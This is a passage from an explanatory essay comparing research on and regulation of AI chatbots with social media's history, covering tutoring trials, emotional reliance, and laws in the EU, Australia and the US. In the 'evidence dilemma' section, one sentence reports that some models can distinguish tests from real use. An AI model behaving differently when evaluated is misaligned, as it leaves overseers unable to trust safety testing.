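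The Khan Academy grades gained an extra 0.06 standard deviations a year, rising to 0.08 in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, said he wanted to focus instead on 0.14, the paper's estimate of the effect of a full year of active participation. But Oreopoulos and Low point out that practice on Khan Academy without AI brings similar gains, so practice alone could explain the results.

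Pupils' limited use of Khanmigo, recorded in its message logs, may explain this result. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the median pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and messaged it in only 17% of sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for any keen pupil who wanted one, but "most students don't use it that way". In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers built whole lessons around the chatbot, and 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours requested.

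#### The Maryland result

The study that found a loss took place at the University of Maryland. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost wanted a study of the university's AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students, which is close to the order Suskind asks for. In the autumn of 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave the assistant to half of 30 instructors, who together taught 2,379 students. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on each course's materials.

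*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement* reports that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the AI tutor than in sections of the same course without it. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this estimate is less statistically certain. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 standard deviations, a large drop.

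But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students in the AI classes ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those opened it only once. If the assistant harmed only its users, their grades would have had to fall by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15) to produce the average loss. That would take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class, which isn't credible for a tool that many users tried only once.

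Something else must explain most of the difference. With so few instructors, a handful of strict graders in the AI group could have a large effect. The assistant's arrival may also have made students feel freer to use other chatbots. Liu and colleagues say that the results need to be read in light of AI use elsewhere in the university and society. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering them, so the study provides little evidence about tutoring.

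A later trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026), measured learning more reliably, mostly through supervised pen-and-paper exams. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, and learning improved by 0.32 standard deviations, with a range from 0.06 to 0.59. Together, the trials suggest that AI helps when a teacher plans the work around it, and that simply making it available does little.

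### Emotional reliance

There is less evidence on attachment to chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports the best-known experiment. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

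The assigned voice and topic made no clear difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in. The researchers didn't randomise hours of use, so this may be because lonely people used the chatbot more, a problem social media researchers also faced. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off overall.

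*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, reviews the newer work. Companion apps now have tens of millions of users. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on social health. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, the report's figure, this would be about a million people.

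OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its 700 million weekly users, or about 490,000 people. Any population that large includes many people in a mental health crisis, so the number doesn't show that chatbots caused the symptoms. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, but they cite research suggesting that chatbots can amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. Those people may also be the heaviest users. If so, average effects would hide serious harm to a few, as they may have done with social media.

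### Skill loss at work

The most striking result on skills comes from Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel by camera. Doctors there found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the system arrived and in 22.4% three months afterwards. Bengio and colleagues, who cite the study, call this a drop of 6%, but it is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

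It would be worrying if the doctors had become less attentive after a few months, because a clinic may lose its AI system to a fault or a cancelled contract. But the study compared different patients at different times, so some other change at the clinics may explain the result. The AI was also an image-recognition system, which doctors use passively, unlike a chatbot.

For generative AI, the closest evidence is about teachers. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports on a randomised trial in which some teachers got an AI teaching assistant. Their pupils felt less motivated to learn, and pupils of the initially weakest teachers also scored lower on final exams. The researchers suspect that teachers used AI as a crutch, as Bastani and colleagues concluded pupils did. The trial shows that teaching was worse with the tool, but it doesn't show whether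 the teachers would now teach worse without it.

### The moving target

A trial tests the model available when it starts. AI companies keep releasing newer models while researchers teach the lessons, mark the tests, analyse the results and write them up. The table shows this for four of the learning studies. Its last column gives an example of a stronger model from the same company.

| Study | Model tested | Dates of trial | Published | Stronger model from the same company |
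|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | July 2024; in a journal, July 2025 | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| Google and Fab AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3 Pro | October 6 to December 5, 2025 | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, during the trial) |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khanmigo, on OpenAI's models | Autumn 2024 to spring 2026 | August 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025, during the trial) |
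| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Autumn 2025 | October 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025, before the trial) |

OpenAI had replaced the model used in the Maryland study before the first class met. By publication, the companies had released further models, so the gap was wider than the table suggests. A company can answer almost any bad result by saying that its product has since improved. Critics can also dismiss good results as outdated, since a newer version might be more likely to flatter users or give away answers.

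Better models would fix some of the problems found in trials but not others. If pupils did badly because the chatbot made arithmetic mistakes, a better model would fix that, but it wouldn't make pupils do the exercises. In Tennessee, pupils ignored a tutor that could already have helped them. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically on the exercise page, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it.

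New features may still change behaviour. Barshay describes Goblins, a maths website that let pupils in Arizona talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half of the 6,000 pupils did at least two problems a week, a much larger share than usually stick with educational software, though only 6% used it for half an hour a week. Those who used it more scored higher at the end of the year, but they were not randomly assigned to do so and may have been keener.

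Researchers are trying to keep their evaluations up to date as AI tools change. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students from all subjects to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and tests them on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. It adds new AI models as they become available. It found that AI and human tutoring brought equivalent gains. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) has teachers run quick trials of an AI revision platform for British science exams.

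In the British trials, pupils assigned to the AI platform scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group, but only 644 of the 929 pupils who started took the final test, and the control group lost more pupils than the AI group. The true gain was larger if the control pupils who left were the weaker ones, and smaller if they were keen pupils who didn't need the revision.

Google and Fab AI let the model change during the trial, so pupils switched to Gemini 3 Pro when it came out in the seventh week, as they would have in any classroom. This makes the trial more realistic, but it can't show which model produced the results.

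### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

Evidence about the effects of AI tools is slow to emerge for several reasons. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release often fail to show how it will behave in real use. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests even less reliable. AI companies hold most of the information about their products and how people use them, as social media companies did. They also risk losing customers to competitors if they delay a release to run more tests.

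University policy on AI tutors is a small-scale example of the dilemma. A university that read Liu and colleagues' paper in October 2026 might have withdrawn its AI assistant. A month later, the trial across 19 universities would have given it a reason to bring AI back in a different form. But a university that had waited since 2023 would have let several years of students use chatbots without guidance.

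The dilemma is easiest to manage when effects show up quickly. A school can test an AI tutor for a term and drop it if scores fall, with only modest harm done. Effects that take years are much harder to manage, because the tool may already have shaped a child's habits by the time anyone can measure the harm. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with more serious risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, where a catastrophe could happen before there is proof of the danger.

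### Weeks and years

Researchers are studying AI much earlier and more closely than they studied social media, so critics of the precedent argument can fairly say that society isn't repeating its mistake. The Turkish trial became public about 20 months after ChatGPT's release. In Tennessee, researchers could match each pupil's messages to the exercise they were working on, which is far better than asking people to remember how long they spent on Facebook. AI companies have also published some uncomfortable findings about their own products, while Meta kept the result of its 2020 experiment private. However, AI companies still choose what to publish, and good studies remain a small part of the research. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026), a newsletter post critical of AI in schools, cites a Stanford review in which only 20 of 800 studies of AI in schools could show cause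 and effect.

The more serious reply is that nearly all of these trials are short. The Turkish pupils had four sessions, the OpenAI and MIT experiment lasted four weeks, and Contractor and Reyes tested their students again after one week. If relying on chatbots lowered a pupil's unaided writing by 0.01 standard deviations a month, an eight-week trial would show a loss of about 0.02. A loss that small could not have been distinguished from zero in the Sierra Leone trial, where the uncertainty range extended 0.23 either side of the estimate. Over six years of secondary school, the loss would add up to 0.72, nearly twice the fall in grades reported in the Maryland trial.

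The number is invented, and a slow gain would be just as hard to see. Early effects may also fade as the novelty wears off. Google and Fab AI themselves say that quick trials can only complement the longer research needed on lasting effects. Bengio and colleagues say the lack of long-term evidence is a main obstacle to judging how AI affects people's autonomy, particularly for children, whose early experience with AI may shape how their skills develop.

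Long studies also need people who don't use AI, and such people are becoming scarce, especially among young adults. Students in Maryland's control group could use ChatGPT, so the trial in effect compared a university assistant plus ChatGPT with ChatGPT alone. Non-users are still easier to find among younger children, but a study that starts with them takes a long time. If one started now and took as long as the Melbourne study of social media, its results would come out in 2040.

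## How late the rules came

Measured in years, rules for AI have arrived much sooner than rules for social media did. California's law on companion chatbots took effect about three years after ChatGPT's release. American teenagers had been using Instagram for almost 16 years before Meta had to accept binding limits on their time there. But chatbots spread so quickly that when the California law took effect, the share of American teenagers using them was similar to Instagram's. Regulators have barely begun to enforce the rules for either technology.

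Regulatory lag is the time between a technology coming into wide use and binding rules for it being enforced. It consists of four delays: the time it takes somebody to notice a problem, a legislature or court to decide what to do, the decision to take effect, and an authority to make companies obey it. A town might lower a speed limit within a month of a fatal crash, but drivers won't slow down if the signs take a year to arrive and the police never stop anyone.

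Regulatory delays can come before or after a decision, though people who complain that the law is slow are usually thinking of the time taken to decide. In the case against Meta, it took much longer to notice the problem than to decide the case. Australia decided on its rule within days but has struggled to enforce it in the year since it took effect.

Only binding rules are counted here, because companies can drop their own safety measures whenever they like. Facebook and Twitter, for example, ended the access they had given to researchers.

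### Explanations for the delay

The best-known explanation for late regulation is the Collingridge dilemma, set out by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, but by the time they are known, so much depends on it that it is hard to change.

For example, Instagram's founders could easily have left out like counts in October 2010, but nobody had a reason to ask them to. By 2026 there were reasons to hide the counts, but getting them hidden from American teenagers took dozens of states nearly three years of litigation.

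Collingridge thought trying to get better at forecasting was mostly hopeless, so he advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong. People who make the precedent argument tend to read his dilemma as a case for acting early, but his advice also covers how to act. For example, a town can follow it by keeping its coin meters for a few years after it introduces a parking app.

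The dilemma is less bleak if there is a period when people know enough to act and can still change things. Social media hardly had such a period, since more than two-thirds of American adults were already using it when the first good trials appeared in 2018 and 2019. AI may have a longer one, because researchers ran a large school trial within a year of ChatGPT's release.

The "pacing problem" is that legislatures work slowly, whereas Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if they worked quickly. The phrase comes from *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book that the American law professor Gary Marchant edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant argued that the gap widens because technologies develop faster while legislatures, agencies and courts get slower. He discussed several remedies, including sunset clauses, which make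 a law expire unless legislators renew it, so that outdated rules don't stay in force by default.

Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor in Sydney, disputes the idea that law always lags behind technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she points out that most laws still work when technology changes, since fraud by phone is still fraud. Problems arise when people can do something no law foresaw, when it is unclear how an old law applies, or when an old law covers too much or too little or no longer serves any purpose. On this view, it makes more sense to ask which rule is missing or unclear than how far the law as a whole has fallen behind.

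The history of social media supports her argument surprisingly well. Two of the American laws that matter most for social media are older than Facebook. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post, which helped the platforms grow. In 1998 it passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, and this is why most platforms set 13 as their minimum age. Congress had therefore set the rules for younger children years before Facebook existed, but enforcement against the company that ran Facebook came late.

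Regulators can also act quickly under existing law. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used the EU's general privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes that included asking users their age. But existing laws cover only the problems they were written for, and privacy law had little to offer on harms that don't come from the use of personal data, such as a chatbot telling a lonely 14-year-old that it loves her.

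### The case against Meta

In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court, and 29 of them took the case to trial, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*. The states relied on existing laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists COPPA and California's laws on false advertising and unfair competition. The states said Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by children, had misled the public about the risks and had collected data from under-13s.

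In June 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to dismiss the states' claims before trial. She also ruled that, if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements on parental notice and consent (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The trial began on August 18. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied in testimony on August 25 that he had hidden safety information from the public. The two sides settled the next day, and the judge approved the deal at once (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026).

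Under the settlement, users under 18 get a daily limit of two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined, and the apps lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these defaults. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default, block cosmetic surgery filters and let teenagers choose a feed that its algorithms haven't personalised. Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block have an initial term of five.

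Unlike Meta's own policies, these terms are enforceable in court, and an independent auditor with access to the company's data and staff will report to the states. Some of the terms require Meta to continue what it already did. Meta (2026) said it would "maintain" private accounts by default for teenagers and its current limits on what they see, both of which it could have dropped at any time before August 2026.

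Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion over ten years, including a separate deal with Texas, without admitting wrongdoing. Only about $12.7 billion of that is certain, or around $1.3 billion a year, which is well under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. The states get the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar restrictions, including a one-hour daily limit, and make matching payments. Meta's limits would then tighten to one hour per app and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

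Meta is urging its rivals to join the deal, even though that would cost it $5.3 billion. A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta loses users' attention as long as it is the only company with a limit. For the same reason, the deal may do little for teenagers by itself. As in a collective trap, teenagers limited on one app can still find their friends on another. TikTok and YouTube have no obvious reason to volunteer, though the states now have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to press them.

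Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, called the deal a "significant milestone" but objected that it lets Meta define harm and does not change the recommendations that keep teenagers hooked (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, 2026). The changes apply only in the United States, and New Mexico and Florida did not join the deal. New Mexico had won its own case weeks earlier, when a state judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its apps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

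The press published Facebook's internal research 15 years after the site opened to the public. The states sued two years later and settled nearly three years after that, almost 20 years after the opening. If the press reports mark when the problem was noticed, noticing it took three times as long as everything that followed. This division is rough, since Harris and others had complained earlier. Still, a faster court would have saved at most a year or two, while a law requiring companies to publish what they knew might have saved many more.

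### Australia's age limit

Australia's parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in late November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The rule took effect on December 10, 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts and can be fined up to A$109.2 million if they don't, but children and parents face no penalty.

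Within days, the companies had deactivated, removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts, and the government announced that the law was working (Prime Minister of Australia, *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*). The companies had blocked another 300,000 by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so 5 million accounts is more than two for each of them. Many must have been spares or long abandoned, so the total is a poor measure of how many children left.

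The better evidence comes from a study by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as academic partner. eSafety surveyed more than 4,000 children and families before the rule took effect and again three months after, in March 2026.

| Australian under-16s | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
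| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

About a fifth of the children with accounts no longer had one, but only one user in twenty had stopped using social media. The two figures differ because many under-16s use social media without an account, for instance by watching videos while logged out, which the rule doesn't forbid. The share doing so rose from 33.5% before the rule took effect to 39.4% afterwards. The rule may still have done these children some good, since they can't post, exchange messages or build up a personal feed while logged out.

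The most encouraging result is that fewer children felt left out. A collective trap weakens when people feel less excluded for staying away. Parents also told eSafety that they felt less pressure and were less likely to think that all their children's friends were on social media. If this continues, fewer of today's ten-year-olds may want an account. However, parents became less aware of what their daughters and their 10- to 12-year-olds were doing online.

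Later research is less encouraging. A study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, described in Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Although 57 had lost an account, 105 had kept or created at least one, and they spent about as long on social media each day as a group surveyed in 2024. Hannah Jarman, a researcher at Deakin University, found that more than nine in ten 12- to 17-year-olds reported no change in their use. But her sample included 16- and 17-year-olds, who had no reason to change because the rule doesn't cover them.

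Getting round the age checks was easy. The Queenslander's *'I went from 15 to 53'* (2026) takes its title from a 15-year-old who lost her Instagram account, scanned her mother's ID and got back in. Many children didn't even have to do that. Of those who still had an account, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, according to Social Media Today.

Enforcement was slow. In eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, the regulator aimed to decide on action by the middle of the year. It is investigating Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. To win a penalty in court, it must show what steps each company could reasonably have taken, what they would have cost, how well they would have worked and which ones the company took. The regulator announced its first fine on December 9, 2026, a day before the rule's first anniversary.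 TikTok must pay A$364,000, a third of 1% of the maximum, for failing to hand over documents, according to CNA's *Australia hits TikTok with first fine over social media ban* (2026).

Even so, pressure from the regulator may be having some effect. Meta (2026) reports that it had removed just over 750,000 Australian accounts by the end of June and 1.5 million by the end of November, so it removed about as many in those five months as it had before then.

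Australia's parliament has since passed a broader law, a "digital duty of care", which takes effect in November 2027. It will require online services to shield children from content that glorifies extremism, crime or eating disorders, and to let users turn off algorithmic feeds.

The Australian result probably fits Collingridge's argument, since legislators easily passed a rule in 2024 but struggled to change a habit that 86% of children had. But the first year is a weak test of whether late rules can work, because the platforms hadn't yet applied the rule to half the children who kept accounts, and habit can't explain that. The next round of results will be more informative if the investigations end in fines large enough to matter to the companies.

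### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Lawmakers started before the technology was widely used, when its effects were still hard to predict, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. The draft classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants or marking exams. A model like the one behind ChatGPT can do any of these things and thousands of others, so it did not fit neatly into the draft's categories. The EU's governments and parliament had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

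The law has taken effect in stages:

- **August 2024:** The Act entered into force, with almost no duties yet.
- **February 2025:** Bans on certain uses began, including AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age.
- **August 2025:** Duties on makers of general-purpose models began, such as documenting each model and, for the most powerful ones, assessing and reducing serious risks.
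- **August 2, 2026:** The Commission gained powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.
- **August 2027:** Models that were already on sale before August 2025 must comply.

With its new powers the Commission can examine a model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

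The duties on high-risk uses were also supposed to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, after the law had passed, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. On that timetable, job applicants would get the law's protections more than six years after it was first proposed.

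The EU is also a fair test of the pacing problem, because the same institutions wrote laws for both technologies. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, in December 2020. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023, and the Commission imposed its first fine, €120 million on X (formerly Twitter), in December 2025, five years after the proposal. For the AI Act, five years and three months passed between the proposal and the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models. So the EU made law at about the same speed both times. Its rules reached AI at a much earlier stage because it began drafting them before the product was out, whereas it began drafting the platform rules 14 years after Facebook opened to everyone.

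Belli doubts that the AI Act's duties amount to much, because they rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. A company runs the tests, chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour it is looking for, and nobody outside has to confirm the result. He contrasts this with European food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities take their own samples. The comparison is a little unfair, since scientists agreed long ago on how to test milk for bacteria, while nobody has a settled test for whether a chatbot will deceive its users. But the weakness he describes is real, and Béjar similarly complains that the settlement lets Meta define harm.

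### American rules on AI

The United States has no general AI law, so the states have moved first. California's governor signed two AI bills in autumn 2025, and both took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 covers the largest developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Belli's criticism applies to SB 53 too, because the developers write the plans themselves.

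SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York has a narrower law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025.

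California lets people harmed by a violation sue the company, so enforcement doesn't have to wait for a regulator. The Meta settlement gives private individuals no new right to sue over a breach, although those who had their own claims keep them. But SB 243's protections for minors depend on the company knowing a user's age, which it may not know if it never asks. Australia's experience suggests that many minors could go undetected.

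The federal government has done less than the states. Huamani and Ortutay report that bills on children's privacy, chatbots and AI toys have passed Senate subcommittees with support from both parties but are still far from becoming law. The Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill, got further. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse. The Trump administration argues that regulation, especially state by state, could slow American companies and lose the country its lead in AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the states to keep doing most of the regulating, as they do with driving permits and gun laws.

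An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), an analysis in the law and national security publication Lawfare, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

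This is the best American result on speed, because officials could act on a model within days. It also fits Bennett Moses's view that governments often already have a law they can use. But a company can't plan around a rule that officials apply case by case, and the public can't easily check whether they apply it fairly. Using an old power quickly may therefore shorten the lag but still leave a country without the rules it needs.

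### Like with like

The next table compares the main rules. The count starts in September 2006 for social media, when Facebook opened to everyone, and in November 2022 for AI, when ChatGPT was released.

| Rule | Took effect | Years after launch | Enforcement by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (largest platforms) | August 2023 | 17 | First fine, December 2025 |
| Australia's minimum age | December 2025 | 19 | One small fine, over documents |
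| Meta's settlement with US states | August 2026 | 20 | Auditor and court oversight |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025 | 2.7 | Power to fine since August 2026 |
| California's law on companion chatbots | January 2026 | 3.1 | Users can sue |

Rules came much sooner for AI than for smartphones, but the choice of starting date makes the difference look a little larger. Companion chatbots are older than ChatGPT. Replika, one of the best known, came out in 2017, eight years before California's law. Counting from wide use, when half of adults use the technology, also narrows the gap by shortening the smartphone lag. Smartphones reached that point in the United States only at the end of 2012. Australia's rule came 13 years later and the Meta settlement nearly 14. Chatbots reached wide use only around the beginning of 2026, when California's law was taking effect, so the lag was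 close to zero.

#### Teen accounts

Company measures followed the same pattern. Meta introduced teen accounts on Instagram, with stricter default settings for under-18s, in 2024, nearly 14 years after the app's launch. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, less than four years after releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI's accounts rule out romantic conversations and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. The usual comparison is twelve years against four because it counts from Meta's purchase of Instagram in 2012.

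Huamani and Ortutay think AI companies may be moving faster because they have watched regulators and the public turn on social media. If so, the precedent is already having some of the effect its proponents want. Legal pressure probably mattered as well. Instagram introduced teen accounts less than a year after the states sued Meta, and OpenAI introduced its own when California's law was in force and families were suing the company over teenagers' deaths. Neither case seems to offer much evidence of what companies do without such pressure.

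#### The share already using it

A delay in regulation can be measured in years or by how many people already rely on the technology when a rule arrives. That number affects how hard the rule will be to apply, as Australia's experience with a habit shared by 86% of children suggests.

Legislators can regulate a new service sooner than an older one and still find that just as many people already use it, because it spread faster. Suppose one service gains 4% of all teenagers every year and the first binding rule comes after 16 years, when 64% of teenagers use it. If another service gains 20% a year and its rule comes after 3.2 years, the share is also 64%, because the rule came five times as quickly but the service also spread five times as fast.

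The real figures are close to the invented ones. In Pew Research Center polls, about six in ten American teenagers used Instagram in 2025, the year before the settlement, and 64% used chatbots that same year, just before California's law took effect. Social media's first binding limits on teenagers' time and AI's first companion rules therefore came when similar shares of teenagers used the products, although the social media limits took almost 16 years to arrive and the AI rules took three.

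The match is only approximate. About half of teenagers used Instagram every day, compared with about three in ten for chatbots, so measured by daily use, the AI rules came earlier. The comparison is also between one app and a whole category of products. Among adults, faster adoption only partly offsets the earlier arrival of AI rules. Chatbots took a little under 60% as long as smartphones to reach half of American adults, so an AI rule after three years is equivalent to a smartphone rule after five or six. No country had national rules for smartphone use by then, so AI's rules are early even after this adjustment.

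The share of users also leaves out how many people grew up before the rules came, which the delay in years reflects. Instagram had reached about half of American teenagers by 2015, so a rule that year would have applied to nearly as many users as the 2026 rule did. But everyone who turned 13 between Instagram's launch and the summer of 2021 was an adult by the time of the settlement. Those Americans, about 11 years' worth or more than 40 million people, spent all their teenage years without the protections that the states have now won. The equivalent number for ChatGPT is zero, since a child who turned 13 on the day of its release was 16 when California's law took effect.

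A long delay matters most if the harm falls on people while they are young, because each extra year exposes another group of children. The share of people already using a technology matters more if the main worry is that society won't be able to change course. Haidt mostly makes the first kind of argument, and Evins mostly makes the second. AI's record looks considerably better on the length of the delay than on the share of people already using it.

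### Confidence in regulators

In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, Gottfried and colleagues found. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

The five-point rise combines two large shifts in opposite directions. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. The most likely reason is that the presidency changed hands between the two polls. Many people seem to have been judging who was in charge as much as whether officials can understand the technology. But even among supporters of the governing party, most had little or no confidence.

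People who fear the government will overregulate a useful industry and people who fear it will do nothing would give the same answer to this question. The second fear is probably more common, since two-thirds of the public also said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly.

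## What it takes for a society to adapt

Societies usually adapt to a technology more slowly than people adopt it, because adapting requires many people and organisations to change together. A student can decide on her own to start using ChatGPT for her essays tonight. For her school to adapt, students and teachers need to agree on new norms about what counts as cheating, and teachers need to learn how to set work that still teaches something. The exam board may have to replace coursework with supervised exams, and legislators may have to decide what a chatbot company can do with pupils' data.

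These changes also delay each other. Teachers don't want to drop the essay while the exam board still marks it, and the board doesn't want to change the exam until teachers can prepare pupils for a new one.

### Cultural lag

In his 1922 book *Social Change*, the American sociologist William Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag". According to the Society for the History of Technology's summary of his theory, modern change usually begins with an invention, and institutions adjust to it afterwards. Ogburn also expected inventions to come faster and faster, because each one combines things that already exist. Ten inventions can be paired in 45 ways, and twenty in 190. Institutions have no similar reason to adjust faster.

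His main test was compensation for accidents at work. By about 1870, factory machines were injuring large numbers of American workers, but the law still suited small workshops. Injured workers had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault, and they usually lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Most states began to pass laws that compensated workers regardless of fault only from about 1910, some 40 years after such injuries became common.

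According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, Ogburn's idea was popular until the 1950s, but critics called it subjective. People have to judge whether an institution is behind, and they disagree. A school that lets pupils use phones at lunch may have failed to adapt, or it may have considered the question and decided that this is fine. The lag is easiest to measure when nearly everyone agrees that there is a problem, as they eventually did about factory accidents.

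### Rebuilding the factory

In his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economist Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for productivity. The article is still the standard account of a technology whose benefits took decades to appear.

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network. But in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, as the newsletter Faster, Please! reports from David's article. Motors did not supply half of factories' mechanical power until around 1920, four decades after the first power stations.

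In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Builders gave the factory several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, and Buteau, summarizing David's argument, says they gained almost nothing in productivity. The gains came from the unit drive, which gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then do without the overhead shafts, put up light single-storey buildings and place machines in the order the work moved.

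Suppose a factory has 100 machines that need one horsepower each, and turning the shafts that drive them takes another 50. Running ten machines for a late order takes 60 horsepower with shafts and 10 with separate motors. Replacing the steam engine with one large motor doesn't save the extra 50 horsepower, because the motor still has to turn the shafts. The owner saves it only by rebuilding, and an owner whose old building still works has a good reason to wait. Engineers, architects and managers also had to learn how to design and run the new kind of factory.

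David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the gains from electrification to the years after the First World War, when productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply. Electricity was probably not the only cause, since immigration had fallen and wages had risen, giving owners more reason to save labour.

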